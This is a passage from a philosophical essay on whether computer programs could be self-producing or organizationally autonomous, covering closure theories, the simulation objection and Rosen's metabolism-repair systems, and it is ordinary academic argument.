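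1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Landauer's limit sets the minimum heat released by erasing information, whatever the erasure achieves. A program that erased a trillion bits every second would have to give off at least 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ watts of heat. The 100-watt program in the example uses tens of billions of times more. Even a computer that ran exactly at the limit would turn its energy into heat and repair nothing. The limit supports the existence claim, that software has to run on something physical, but not the idea that a program maintains itself by running.

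Computation can contribute to the physical maintenance of the hardware it runs on. Software that slows down an overheating processor makes it last longer, so the hardware and the program depend on each other. A program that earned the money for its own electricity would make its power supply depend on what it computed. But these programs protect or pay for what others make, while the synthase helps power the production of its own replacement.

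### Acting and self-building

Robots, unlike plain programs, have bodies and motors, and some carry their own energy. In *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that these features aren't enough to make robots like organisms. In the simplest organisms, building the body and acting on the surroundings are two aspects of one organization, and the distinction between them is "entirely conceptual". For example, many bacteria swim by turning long filaments, which are powered by the same proton gradient that drives ATP synthase. Swimming towards sugar brings in the food that restores the gradient.

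Moreno and colleagues give another example, the movement of ions across the membrane, which changes the cell's surroundings and keeps the cell from bursting. They call the processes that produce a system "constitutive" and those that manage its exchanges with the surroundings "interactive", and they complain that robotics research has concentrated almost entirely on the interactive ones.

They don't rule out an autonomous artificial system. If people produced one, they write, the fact that it was alive would matter more than the fact that it was artificial. But they think nobody could fully design one, because an autonomous system has to create its own identity. People could at most set up conditions in which it would develop.

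Existing robots do separate acting from self-building, but this is a weak argument against software in general, because evolution separated the two as well. Moreno and Etxeberria describe how some groups of moving organisms grew larger and developed a specialized system for sensing and moving. Metabolism still builds and sustains this system, but the system's sensorimotor activity is decoupled from metabolism. A functionalist could say that software is related to hardware as a nervous system is related to the rest of the body.

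The analogy between brains and software fails for most programs, because a brain guides an animal to food, and some of that food goes into rebuilding the brain. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, define regulation as second-order control, meaning control over the processes that produce and maintain a system's parts. A bacterium regulates itself when it runs out of one sugar and switches on the genes for digesting another. An air traffic control program controls aircraft. For the analogy to hold, it would also have to control whatever keeps its own hardware working.

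In the later paper *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), Moreno looks for the simplest agent that could exist, natural or artificial, and so for the simplest material building blocks that could be organized into one. Moreno argues that researchers need to study how agents arose in biology as well as try to synthesize them in the laboratory, partly because this history can help them make artificial agents.

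*Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018), by contrast, rejects the claim that agency essentially requires metabolism, because facts about the agents we know don't settle what agents could be like. It accepts that organisms differ in important ways from today's robots. The argument seems right about agency, since a system might have goals for reasons unrelated to its upkeep. But it gives less support to the idea that software could have organizational autonomy, because a system that maintains nothing lacks that autonomy by definition, however sophisticated its goals are.

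One proposal would give robots constitutive processes without a metabolism. Moreno and colleagues report that some researchers, including Moreno, have suggested that patterns of sensing and moving could themselves form an autonomous organization. A habit might be a simple case, if acting on it strengthens the connections that produce it and the habit fades with disuse. The habit would then maintain itself as a pattern in a body that something else maintains, which is close to what a functionalist wants to say about programs.

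### Parts that decay

Bich and Arnellos give a different argument for excluding machines. They argue that a robot that repairs itself whenever something damages it is not autopoietic, because it is stable until something external damages it. A cell's components, by contrast, keep degrading on their own, and other processes in the cell use them up or transform them. On this view, autopoiesis can exist only in a domain whose components are as unstable and as open to transformation as molecules are.

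They also distinguish two kinds of closure. In the weaker kind, the results of a system's operations stay within the system, as when the neurons in a network act only on one another. In the stronger kind, the production of every component can be traced to processes within the system. The weaker kind doesn't depend on where the components come from, so a network of permanent, factory-made parts could have it.

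Whether a program passes the test of instability depends on the hardware that stores it. Its code can sit on a disk for years without help, but a computer's main memory usually stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks away. Standard memory circuits therefore recharge every cell about every 64 milliseconds. The patterns that make up a running program are thus physically unstable and must be restored repeatedly. In today's machines, a memory controller does this with no help from the program.

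Reading a row of this kind of memory also recharges it, so engineers could switch off the automatic refresh and leave the job to software. Two routines on such a machine could each keep reading the memory that holds the other, with no copy of either on disk. If one stopped, the other would fade, usually within seconds or minutes, and the first could not then be restored. Unlike the two monitoring programs that restart each other after a crash, these routines would preserve their own stored code, which would decay without them. They would be precarious even though no modeller had written a rule to make them decay.

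The requirement that parts be unstable therefore excludes most software, but not all. The requirement that parts transform one another is harder to assess. Programs can take code apart and build new code from it, much as enzymes do with proteins. But Bich and Arnellos include among the processes of a living system the breakdown of components to release energy for other processes, so a molecule that has served as a tool can later become fuel. Code can serve as a tool or raw material, but a program never gets the energy it runs on from deleting a file. If autopoiesis requires using components as fuel, no program could be autopoietic. Bich and Arnellos don't say that it does. They describe the components a system needs in terms of their relations to one another, which can't rule out electronic components in advance.

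The two routines also would not build or repair the capacitors. They maintain patterns of charge in factory-made cells, which is enough for closure only if the program is the pattern rather than the charged silicon.

### Is closure too easy to achieve?

If closure can occur in patterns of charge, it may occur in many other unexpected places, and some philosophers think the theory already applies to too many things. Garson (2017) makes this objection in *Against Organizational Functions* to a theory of biological functions based on closure. According to that theory, pumping blood is the heart's function because it helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart.

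Garson begins with an old counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody thinks this is its function. Simple physical systems such as candle flames raise the same worry. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) excludes flames by requiring a system to have differentiated parts, and Garson grants that this probably works.

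Garson's main counterexample is panic disorder, which is complex. Someone who has had a panic attack watches anxiously for unusual bodily sensations. A harmless one, such as lightheadedness from a yoga posture, then seems to signal a heart attack, and the fear brings on another panic attack. The person also starts avoiding the posture, so never learns that it is safe. The vigilance, false belief, avoidance and attacks keep one another going, each in a different way. By the differentiation test, their effects should count as functions, although psychiatrists describe the disorder as a dysfunction.

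Defenders of the theory could say that only contributions to the survival of the whole organism count as functions. Garson replies that this would defeat their purpose, because they want a general theory that could also cover ecosystems. Defenders could instead accept that panic has functions of its own, as the parts of a tumour do. Garson agrees that the parts of a tumour have functions, but his reason is that cancer cells compete and adapt under a kind of natural selection, which doesn't apply to panic attacks.

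*Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* gives another reply, that critics like Garson misunderstand what kind of theory closure is. The paper treats closure as a deliberately general and simplified framework for building models, with potential value in empirical work. Counterexamples damage such a framework less than they would a definition. But this reply also weakens the case against autonomy in software, because a framework that biologists keep general for its usefulness can't establish that closure is impossible outside biology.

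Garson suggests that the theory may work better as an account of biological autonomy than of functions, so the objection does not refute closure itself. But the panic example is awkward for anyone who uses closure to exclude programs. Panic disorder sustains itself in a brain that it neither built nor repairs, just as the two memory routines sustain themselves in a chip. The false belief is also precarious, because it would tend to fade if the person stopped avoiding the evidence against it.

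A theorist who counts the panic loop as closed accepts that a closed system need not maintain the matter it runs in, so can't reject the routines for failing to do so. Closure alone doesn't require a loop to maintain its physical parts, so a theorist who excludes both has to add that requirement. Moreno and his colleagues add it openly when they ask for basic autonomy, and it suits a theory of organisms because organisms rebuild the matter they are made of.

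## Is a simulated self-producing system really self-producing?

If closure doesn't require a system to maintain the matter it runs in, a program could in principle be closed. A critic can still object that the program only simulates whatever it appears to do to itself. The philosopher John Searle used this objection in 1980 against the idea that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. If simulated self-production is like simulated rain, a program that models a self-producing cell doesn't produce itself, however accurate the model is.

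### The plane that doesn't fly

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrates the objection with a story in *Lively fights of fancy* (1997), a book review for Times Higher Education. In the story, Boeing 747s grow on trees, and nobody understands how they fly. One group of researchers tries to build a plane while another tries to simulate one. The simulators finish first and unveil a huge screen on which a 747 takes off, performs tricks and lands, until a child shouts that it's only a cartoon. The simulators may well have found the true principles of flight, and a plane built on them may fly, but the simulation itself does not fly.

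Harnad thinks everyone recognizes that a simulated plane doesn't fly because flying is observable. Nobody can observe the property of being alive, so people feel free to imagine that virtual creatures have it. Self-production is more like flight, because biologists can test whether a cell makes its own membrane by feeding it labelled raw material and looking for the label in the membrane. The question of whether a program produces itself should also have an answer that doesn't depend on how lifelike the display looks.

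In *Artificial Life: Synthetic Versus Virtual*, Harnad (1993) explains that the simulated plane, like any simulation, consists of symbols, which are physical tokens that a machine manipulates according to their shapes. People can interpret these symbols as planets or cells. A good enough simulation of the solar system would have something corresponding to every property of the real planets and would predict their positions far into the future, but it would contain no gravity. A planet has its mass whether or not anyone interprets it, whereas a number in a computer stands for a mass only because someone reads it that way. Harnad holds that growth and metabolism, like heat and motion, are more than symbol manipulation.

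Harnad accepts that artificial life could be made of unfamiliar materials. He thinks this "synthetic life" could differ radically from natural life and still be alive if it had the right causal interactions with the world. *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (Harnad, 1994) leaves open whether a synthetic organism would have to match a natural one molecule for molecule. So his objection to virtual life supports at most the material claim, not the biochemical one.

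### The abstraction fallacy

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) and *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) restate the objection. Both papers are mainly about whether AI could be conscious, but each relies on an account of instantiation, or realization, that applies to any process.

Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. Simulation manipulates physical tokens so that they track relations between concepts, while instantiation replicates the dynamics that make up the process. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis can track how sunlight, water and carbon dioxide become glucose and oxygen, but it won't make any glucose. The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating the abstract description as if it were the physical process.

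The example is convincing, and simulated ATP would be no different. But both papers also argue more generally that no physical system computes anything until someone decides which of its states count as which symbols. Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the key someone applies, the sequence could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices.

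Bishop and Nasuto use a simpler case, an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is.

This is a good reason not to trust labels. If a program contains a membrane only because a programmer named a variable "membrane", renaming the variable "share price" would remove the membrane. But relabelling the gate doesn't change which voltages cause which. Likewise, the two memory routines would keep each other's code from fading however anyone interpreted the charge.

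The functionalist Kanai's slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." In their reply, Bishop and Nasuto concede that some voltages constrain others whether or not anyone is looking. But they argue that having "the right organization" is still an abstract type that many different systems could share, so someone has to decide which systems belong to it.

That answer would also rule out self-production in living cells. A bacterium and a yeast cell are physically different, and both produce themselves, so self-production is an abstract type as well, but that doesn't make the yeast's self-production any less real. Bishop and Nasuto allow that different physical processes might constitute consciousness in different systems, so they can't object to shared types as such.

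They also offer physical identity as a positive test. A storm counts as a storm because it is the relevant pressure gradients and moving moisture, whereas a weather simulation is a different physical process that represents them. The test works for storms because everyone agrees on what a storm consists of, but the two sides disagree about which process is relevant to self-production, so the test can't yet settle that case.

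Lerchner's example of a mechanical heart illustrates the difficulty. The device pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a natural heart does, so he says that it captures only a coarse map of the organ. But it really does move blood, so it realizes pumping, though not hormone release. The question of whether it realizes "the heart" has no useful answer until someone specifies which of the heart's activities matter.

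Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, trace a similar ambiguity to the word "artificial". Artificial light is light, but artificial lime flavouring isn't lime, even if it tastes the same. They argue that people can confidently group lamps with the sun because physics has a theory of what light is, but that researchers don't yet have a comparable theory for deciding what to group with lime. Closure is a candidate for such a theory of self-production, and the definitions of closure don't mention molecules.

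### The same organization in another medium

Langton thought that life is a property of the way matter is organized, not of the matter itself, so anything with the same organization in another medium would also be alive. In a passage Olson quotes, Langton hopes to make computer models that resemble living things closely enough to "become examples of life themselves".

Langton once asked Harnad to suppose that a computer contained a complete encoding of the early Earth, and that virtual organisms evolved in it just as real ones did, through invertebrates and primates to a virtual Langton and a virtual Harnad having the same conversation. If every property of the real biosphere had a counterpart in the virtual one, Langton asked, how could Harnad doubt that the virtual life was real? Harnad accepted the premise but still doubted that the virtual life was real, because a description can correspond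 to its object in every detail without having the object's properties. He thought this should be only slightly harder to see in a running simulation than in a book of sentences about the universe.

The comparison with a book is unfair to Langton, as a toy program shows. The program stores two numbers, one for enzymes and one for membrane, both starting at 100. At each step it removes a tenth of each, then adds enzymes equal to a tenth of the previous membrane figure and membrane equal to a tenth of the previous enzyme figure, so both numbers stay at 100. If someone deletes the line that adds membrane, the membrane figure drops to 90, 81 and 73 over the next three steps, and the enzyme figure follows more slowly, at 100, 99 and 97. The memory states that hold one number therefore affect the states that hold the other, in a way that no sentence in a book affects the next.

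Now suppose someone pauses the program. Both numbers stay at 100 for as long as the computer's memory holds them. In a cell, existing enzymes go on decaying even if a poison stops the cell from making new proteins. In the program, the processor carries out both decay and repair, so a pause stops both. The program therefore copies how the quantities in a cell depend on one another, but not how the cell depends on its own activity to last.

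Langton's principle can be right even though this program doesn't satisfy it. If something in another medium really had a cell's self-maintaining organization, it would be hard to deny that it maintained itself. But as the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989, making a simulation more accurate doesn't turn it into a realization. Adding ten thousand more chemicals to the toy program would make it a better model of a cell, but pausing the program would still preserve them all.

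A defender of the program might say that the processor plays the part of the laws of nature, and that a cell wouldn't decay either if someone could pause those laws. On this view the program is its own world, by whose standards its creatures maintain themselves. Olson reports that the artificial life researcher Steen Rasmussen held a similar view, writing that an artificial organism's reality would be just as real to it as ours is to us. Pattee also took the idea seriously, asking why life should be restricted to environments that aren't symbolic.

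Olson replies by comparing programs with fiction. Nobody thinks that Tolkien created a rocky planet with elves and goblins on it by writing *The Hobbit*. An artificial life program is much more detailed than a novel, because its rules settle what would happen from any starting point, whereas Conan Doyle left no way of working out what Sherlock Holmes would have done outside the stories. But detail doesn't make a description true of anything, and a more specific description is less likely to be true.

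Olson's reply works against the idea that simulated worlds exist somewhere outside the computer, but it does not affect the claim that some of the computer's own physical states maintain one another, which is the only claim a functionalist needs.

### Calculation or digestion?

For some processes, a simulation is also a real instance of the process. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 really adds them and gets 42, and a simulated chess game is a game of chess. But a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) makes the same point about engineering in *Learning from functionalism*. An engineer can use a computer, like pencil and paper, to work out what happens to a bridge under stress, but that doesn't make the computer a bridge.

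One way to tell the two kinds of process apart is to ask whether the simulated product can do the original's job. The answer from a simulated calculator can go on a tax return, because addition relates numbers to numbers and anything that gets the relation right has added. But the sugar from simulated digestion can't feed anyone, because digesting food means breaking it down and the simulation leaves the food untouched.

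Whether self-production in software is real depends on what the system produces. One test is whether the product can do the job of the real thing. A simulated cell fails this test because its simulated enzymes would do nothing in a test tube. A compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions that a machine can run, can pass it. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can translate their own source code and produce a working copy of themselves. The copy will translate programs on any suitable machine, whether or not anyone knows it is a compiler. The self-copying programs in Tierra pass the test for the same reason.

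A part can be real even if its role depends on context. The new compiler works only on the right kind of processor, just as an enzyme works only in the right surroundings.

So the simulation objection rules out models of self-producing cells, but it doesn't apply to programs whose parts are code and which produce more code, because that production isn't simulated. These programs may still fall short of organizational autonomy, since an old compiler stays intact even if it never makes a new one. The two memory routines come closer, because their code would fade without them. A critic who wants to exclude the routines has to show that preserving code isn't enough, which the simulation objection doesn't do.

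### A head, a tape and a loop

Another functionalist reply is that the computer itself, rather than a creature simulated on it, has closure. Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that a physically built Turing machine has operational closure and self-determination, the two conditions by which enactivists classify the nervous system as autonomous. They adopt a mechanistic account of computation, on which a machine computes because of how its parts are organized and not because its symbols mean anything, so their argument avoids Harnad's worry about interpretation.

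Their model is a thermostat. Suppose the temperature sensor is in one house and the radiator in another. The sensor affects the radiator, but the radiator doesn't affect the sensor, so the system has a clear input and output. If both devices are in the same house, the radiator warms the air around the sensor. The air then connects the radiator to the sensor, much as the wire connects the sensor to the radiator. An observer can still call the sensor the input, but only for convenience.

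A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and Villalobos and Dewhurst treat the tape as the head's environment. In a very small example, the tape has two squares and the head has one rule: change the digit it finds, then move to the other square.

| Step | Left square | Right square | Head is over | Head reads | Head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0 | 1 |
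| 2 | 1 | 0 | Right | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Left | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Right | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0 | 1 |

From step 3 on, the head reads only digits it wrote. What it writes depends on what it reads, which in turn depends on what it wrote earlier and where it moved. If it read from one tape and wrote on another, the loop would be open, like the thermostat split between two houses.

For self-determination, Villalobos and Dewhurst draw on Maturana's idea of structural determinism. Things outside a system can trigger changes in it, but the system's own structure determines what those changes are. A light touch has no effect on a marble table but a large effect on a phone. Likewise, a 0 on the tape doesn't instruct the head to write a 1, since a head built differently would leave the 0 alone, and one with a poor sensor might not detect it.

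The machine is structurally determined, but so is every other physical system. Villalobos and Dewhurst acknowledge that Maturana thought so, and he illustrated the idea with push-button machines and tape recorders. A condition that a tape recorder meets can't explain what is special about a nervous system, so the argument depends on closure.

The machine's closure is also weaker than it looks. Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure for finding closure counts one process as depending on another only if stopping the second stops the first. If the head's pen runs dry, the head can no longer write, but it goes on moving and reading the digits already written. Changing a digit by hand alters what the head does next but doesn't stop it either. Writing therefore depends on reading but not the reverse, so the loop has feedback without the mutual dependence that closure requires. Villalobos and Dewhurst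 note that cyberneticists had already described this kind of circularity as feedback. They can fairly reply that enactivists describe the nervous system in the same terms, as a cycle in which an animal's movements affect what it senses and its senses affect how it moves. If so, the enactivists' description is too weak to exclude computers, but the machine still hasn't been shown to have closure in the stricter sense.

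In *Conscious Enactive Computation* (2018), Daniel Estrada tries to improve the argument by looking at closed paths through a finite machine's possible states. The two-square machine has eight possible states, since each square holds one of two digits and the head can be in one of two places. The four states in the table form one circuit, and the other four form another. Any deterministic machine with finitely many states and no outside interference must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In this precise sense, the machine's behaviour closes on itself. But a set of traffic lights also repeats its states, and returning to red doesn't maintain the lamp, so a machine can return to a state without producing the parts that have that state.

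The main problem with the head and tape as a case of self-production is that the loop changes digits but doesn't make any tape, head or motor. If the head wears out, nothing the machine writes will replace it.

### A machine that looks for its own fuel

Villalobos and Dewhurst know that enactivists also require precariousness, and they suggest how a Turing machine might have it. They imagine a mobile machine that runs on chemical energy and computes how to find more, so that its computing and its fuel supply depend on each other. They claim only that such a machine would have some degree of precarious autonomy, "or something close to that".

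The suggestion succeeds where the head-and-tape loop fails, because each process stops without the other. It also doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, since a machine that miscalculates where the fuel is will run out of fuel. But the loop covers only the energy supply. Grey Walter's tortoises already had such a loop for recharging, and neither they nor the imagined machine could replace a worn wheel. Bishop and Nasuto would call such a machine weakly embodied, because engineers made and organized its sensors, motors and controller. They reserve strong embodiment for systems whose activity produces and sustains their materials and control processes.

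In a short account of the argument, Dewhurst goes further and imagines a computing machine that finds its own energy and maintains its own physical structure. He sees nothing in the idea of computation that rules this out, and he seems to be right. Such a machine would have organizational autonomy, but through repairing physical parts, as the material claim requires. It would show that a computer can be autonomous, which few defenders of the material claim need to deny, but not that software alone can be.

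### What would the program have made?

If a program did produce a self-maintaining system, there ought to be an answer to what that system is made of and where it ends. Olson asks whether a computer-generated organism is inside the computer, which bits of matter belong to it if it is, and "what prevents a computer-generated organism from biting me?" These questions matter just as much for autonomy, because a system can't produce its own parts unless some things are its parts.

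One answer is that the system is an abstract object, like the program a company copyrights. Olson's point that patterns don't change counts against this answer too, because something that can't decay doesn't need to maintain itself.

Another answer is that the system is the whole computer. The system would then have a definite location and weight, but the computer exists before the program starts and after it stops, and it may run several such systems at once. Langton himself said that the computers would not be alive.

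That leaves a particular physical pattern, such as the charges that hold a program's code and data at a given time. Unlike an abstract object, a pattern of charge can fade, and unlike the whole computer, it begins and ends with the program. Olson finds a similar view most defensible, but his organism would be some of the metal and silicon itself.

The pattern's boundaries are harder to draw. Operating systems move programs around in memory and copy idle ones to disk, so the same program can end up stored in entirely different electrical charges. Organisms also replace their matter, but they do it themselves. Operating systems also often keep one copy of commonly used code for many programs to share, and it isn't obvious whether that copy is part of all of them or none of them.

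Under the definition of closure, something belongs to the system if the loop maintains it and it helps to maintain the loop. The stored code of each of the two memory routines meets both conditions. The capacitors and the processor help to maintain the loop, but the loop doesn't maintain them, so they aren't part of the system. Shared code would be part of it only if the routines needed that code and kept it from fading. Olson's question therefore has an answer for these routines, but not for the toy cell, whose numbers don't need the program to preserve them.

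The answer creates a problem for the functionalist. If the processor is outside the boundary, the system consists of stored patterns, and the processor performs every operation by which they maintain one another. A bacterium relies on its surroundings for food and warmth, but it builds its proteins with its own ribosomes. A functionalist could put the processor inside the boundary instead, but then the system would contain a part that it neither makes nor repairs.

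### The burden on each side

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that critics of artificial consciousness can't just say "that's only a simulation". They have to name the structure that the artificial system lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. The same standard is reasonable for self-production, and easier to apply, because critics can say what they think is missing: a program doesn't build the machinery that does its work. But they still have to explain why a self-producing system must build that machinery, when no organism builds everything it relies on. They can't just point out that cells build their own, since the functionalist already agrees that cells are self-producing. A better argument would be that a system isn't producing itself if outside machinery does all the productive work.

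The functionalist has to identify the physical states that are supposed to maintain one another, and show by interfering with them that each would be lost without the others. This has to work even with every label, such as "membrane" or "energy", removed from the program. The norns and the toy cell fail this test, while the two memory routines pass. The functionalist then has to explain why the routines, and not the processor, count as maintaining their code. One possible explanation is that the processor would run any other code just as readily, so the code determines whether a pattern lasts or fades. Genes also direct machinery that would read other genes just as readily, but the proteins they specify include the parts of that machinery.

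## Can a computer compute the kind of closure that organisms have?

The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who developed the concept of closure to efficient causation, argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no program can even fully describe the closure that organisms have. He thought this was a deeper problem for software than the gap between simulation and realization. If he was right, the closure that functionalists look for can't exist inside a computer.

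### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen's model is called a metabolism-repair system, and it consists of functions. A function takes one thing and yields another, as doubling takes 3 and yields 6. Metabolism, *f*, takes raw materials and energy, *A*, and yields the cell's working chemistry, *B*:

*B* = *f*(*A*)

Rosen explains why *B* exists with two kinds of cause, named after Aristotle's. The material cause is *A*, the stuff that goes into *B*, and the efficient cause is *f*, which makes *B*. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, suggest reading *f* as the cell's enzymes together with its membrane.

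In physics, the question "why *f*?" has no answer except that this is the law. In an organism it has one, because enzymes wear out and the cell makes new ones. Rosen called this repair and wrote it as a second function, Φ (phi), which yields *f* from *B*:

*f* = Φ(*B*)

Something must also make Φ. A further function could do it, but then something would have to make that function, and so on forever. Rosen's solution was to give the job to something the system already has. In one version of the model, *B* also acts as a function and yields Φ from *f*. He called this step replication, though it has nothing to do with having offspring:

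Φ = *B*(*f*)

Now *f* makes *B*, *B* makes Φ, and Φ makes *f*. The raw materials still come from outside, but the system produces every component that makes something. This is closure to efficient causation, and Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way.

The equations are easier to picture with molecules. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes an imaginary chemistry with three raw materials, S, T and U, and two catalysts:

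- STU joins S and T to make ST.
- SU joins ST and U to make more STU.
- STU also joins S and U to make more SU.

Both catalysts decay, and the reactions replace them. ST corresponds to *B*, STU to *f*, and SU to Φ. Because STU makes both ST and SU, the system matches a second version of Rosen's loop, in which *f* rather than *B* makes Φ. Rosen used that version in his proof.

### Why Rosen thought no machine could be closed

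Rosen called a system a mechanism if a computer can simulate every model of it. Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), reconstruct his argument that no mechanism is closed, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a closed system is a mechanism. Then a finite list of states describes it completely.
2. A system of this kind is the sum of its parts, and each function belongs to a definite part. If a part seems to have two functions, it must really be two parts.
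3. In the loop, *f* makes both *B* and Φ, so it must be two parts.
4. Each part of *f* needs its own maker, so Φ must be two parts as well.
5. But now *f* has two parts of Φ to make, as well as *B*, so it needs a third part, which needs a third maker, and so on without end.
6. So no mechanism is closed to efficient causation. Organisms are closed, so they are not mechanisms, and some models of them are beyond any computer.

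Counting the parts shows why the splitting never stops. If Φ has *n* parts, *f* needs *n* + 1 parts, *n* to make the parts of Φ and one to make *B*. But Φ needs one part for each part of *f*, so *n* would have to equal *n* + 1.

The contradiction depends on step 2. In the imaginary chemistry, a single kind of molecule does two jobs without having to be split. Machines do the same thing, as when a program uses one sorting routine to order names and then prices. So it would not help Rosen to answer that this is how organisms differ from machines.

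Chu and Ho also attack step 2. They imagine a machine built as a pattern in a cellular automaton, next to a blank region of the same size. One cell in the pattern helps carry out the machine's function. If the machine were in the other region, that cell would be blank and would do nothing. Whether a cell has a function therefore depends on the rest of the grid, so even Rosen's simplest machine breaks his rule that functions belong to parts. If machines break the rule too, breaking it can't show that organisms aren't machines. The example isn't conclusive, because a complete list of states would include the rest of the grid. But it does show that someone who examines a part alone may be unable to tell its function.

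A. H. Louie, who studied under Rosen, called this criticism "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007), in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, list three objections from Louie and answer each:

- Louie says that a proven theorem can't have counterexamples. They reply that a correct counterexample would show that the proof was wrong, and that in any case they had only examined one of Rosen's own examples of a machine.
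- Louie says that they defined mechanisms wrongly. They reply that their argument uses only the part of the definition that Louie accepts.
- Louie says that they misdrew Rosen's diagram. They reply that it matches the one in his book.

None of these objections defends step 2. Louie's better point is that Rosen concluded that life was noncomputable, not that artificial life was impossible. Chu and Ho agree that Rosen's result probably wouldn't apply to artificial life made from chemicals.

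### A function that returns itself

Mossio and his co-authors answer Rosen more directly, by solving his equations in a form a computer can run. They use the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. In this notation a function can take any function as input, including itself, and the notation can express anything a Turing machine can compute.

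As a toy example, let *f* be the function that returns *f* for any input. It returns *f* when given the number 7 and also when given *f* itself, so *f*(*f*) = *f*. In many programming languages this takes one or two lines, and the computer finishes at once.

This function already solves Rosen's equations if *B* and Φ are the same function as *f*. Then *f*(*A*) returns *B*, *B*(*f*) returns Φ, and Φ(*B*) returns *f*, as the equations require. It is a silly solution, because one function does every job and ignores its food. A slightly better program has three different functions, each of which accepts only one input:

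| Function | Accepts | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| *f* (metabolism) | *A* | *B* |
| *B* (replication) | *f* | Φ |
| Φ (repair) | *B* | *f* |

The general method used by Mossio and colleagues substitutes *f*(*A*) for *B*, which it equals, wherever *B* occurs, and then substitutes for Φ in the same way. This leaves a single equation in which *f* equals an expression containing only *f* and *A*. If *G* is the rule that builds this expression from *f*, the equation is *f* = *G*(*f*). A solution is a fixed point of *G*, which *G* leaves unchanged, as the rule "halve it and add 1" leaves the number 2 unchanged. The lambda calculus contains an operator, Y, that yields a fixed point for any rule, so *f* = Y(*G*) is a solution.

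With that solution, however, a computer that tries to work out *f*(*A*) never returns *B*, because it has to expand Y(*G*), which gives an expression that starts with another Y(*G*). Mossio and colleagues accept that such cycles may never halt, but reply that the standard theory of computation includes programs that don't halt, and that operating systems run indefinitely. Unlike this *f*, though, an operating system produces results as it runs. Rosen's definition of simulation required the machine to halt with an answer, and Rubin and colleagues object that the lambda-calculus model is no longer computable if computations must halt.

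The three functions in the table avoid this objection, because each returns its answer immediately. They form an endless cycle only if someone keeps running them in turn. Mossio and colleagues offer their own solution only to prove that solutions exist. They say there are unlimited others, and they hope some will make biological sense. They also doubt that Rosen's last equation is biologically accurate, because if Φ corresponds to nucleic acids such as DNA, a cell needs enzymes to make Φ but doesn't make Φ *out of* enzymes.

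Louie and Kercel (2007) offer another defense of Rosen in *Topology and life redux*. They argue that models like his are impredicative and ambiguous, and that because computation forbids ambiguity, computer versions reveal nothing about the key properties of living systems. An impredicative definition picks something out by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's functions refer to one another but not to any such collection, so his loop is circular without being impredicative. They add that impredicative systems can be computable anyway, as with System F, a logic that computer scientists have used to design programming languages.

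Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, attributes the apparent paradox to the absence of time from Rosen's model, and argues that the proof fails once time is included. Time might help because, if today's enzymes make tomorrow's chemistry and that chemistry helps make the next day's enzymes, nothing has to exist before the thing that makes it. A computer can then calculate each day in turn.

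Korbak points out that Rosen's argument also assumes that a model of a living system can ignore what the system is made of. Even a sound proof that closure is noncomputable would not support the material claim that a self-maintaining system must make, repair and power its own physical parts, because the proof leaves out matter and energy.

### Describing closure and having it

Rosen's proof therefore fails to show that computers can't describe closure. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) describes a computer implementation of a simple metabolism-repair system. Mossio and colleagues allow that a complete model of life might still be noncomputable, perhaps because of the turbulent chemistry inside cells, but they don't think closure would be the reason.

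In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) regard Rosen's main insight, that an organism must generate the catalysts it needs, as uncontroversial. They say the controversy is about the logic Rosen used to achieve closure and his further claim that organisms can't have simulable models. Settling whether closure is computable would therefore not change what cells do, or show that a computer does the same.

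Participants in the dispute often conflate whether a program can describe closure with whether running it produces a closed system. The three functions in the table describe a closed loop. But like most stored code, they don't wear out, so *f* would keep working even if someone deleted Φ. And when *B* "returns" Φ, the computer only looks up where Φ already is in memory, whereas a cell that makes an enzyme has one more enzyme than before.

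Mossio and colleagues propose three programs that each write the next. These programs would actually produce code, as a compiler does when it translates itself. Mossio and colleagues concede, however, that this would not give the computer closure to efficient causation in Rosen's strict sense. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine is the read-write head, and no machine built so far makes its own head by running. A simulation turns the original system's efficient causes, such as enzymes, into data that the computer's hardware processes.

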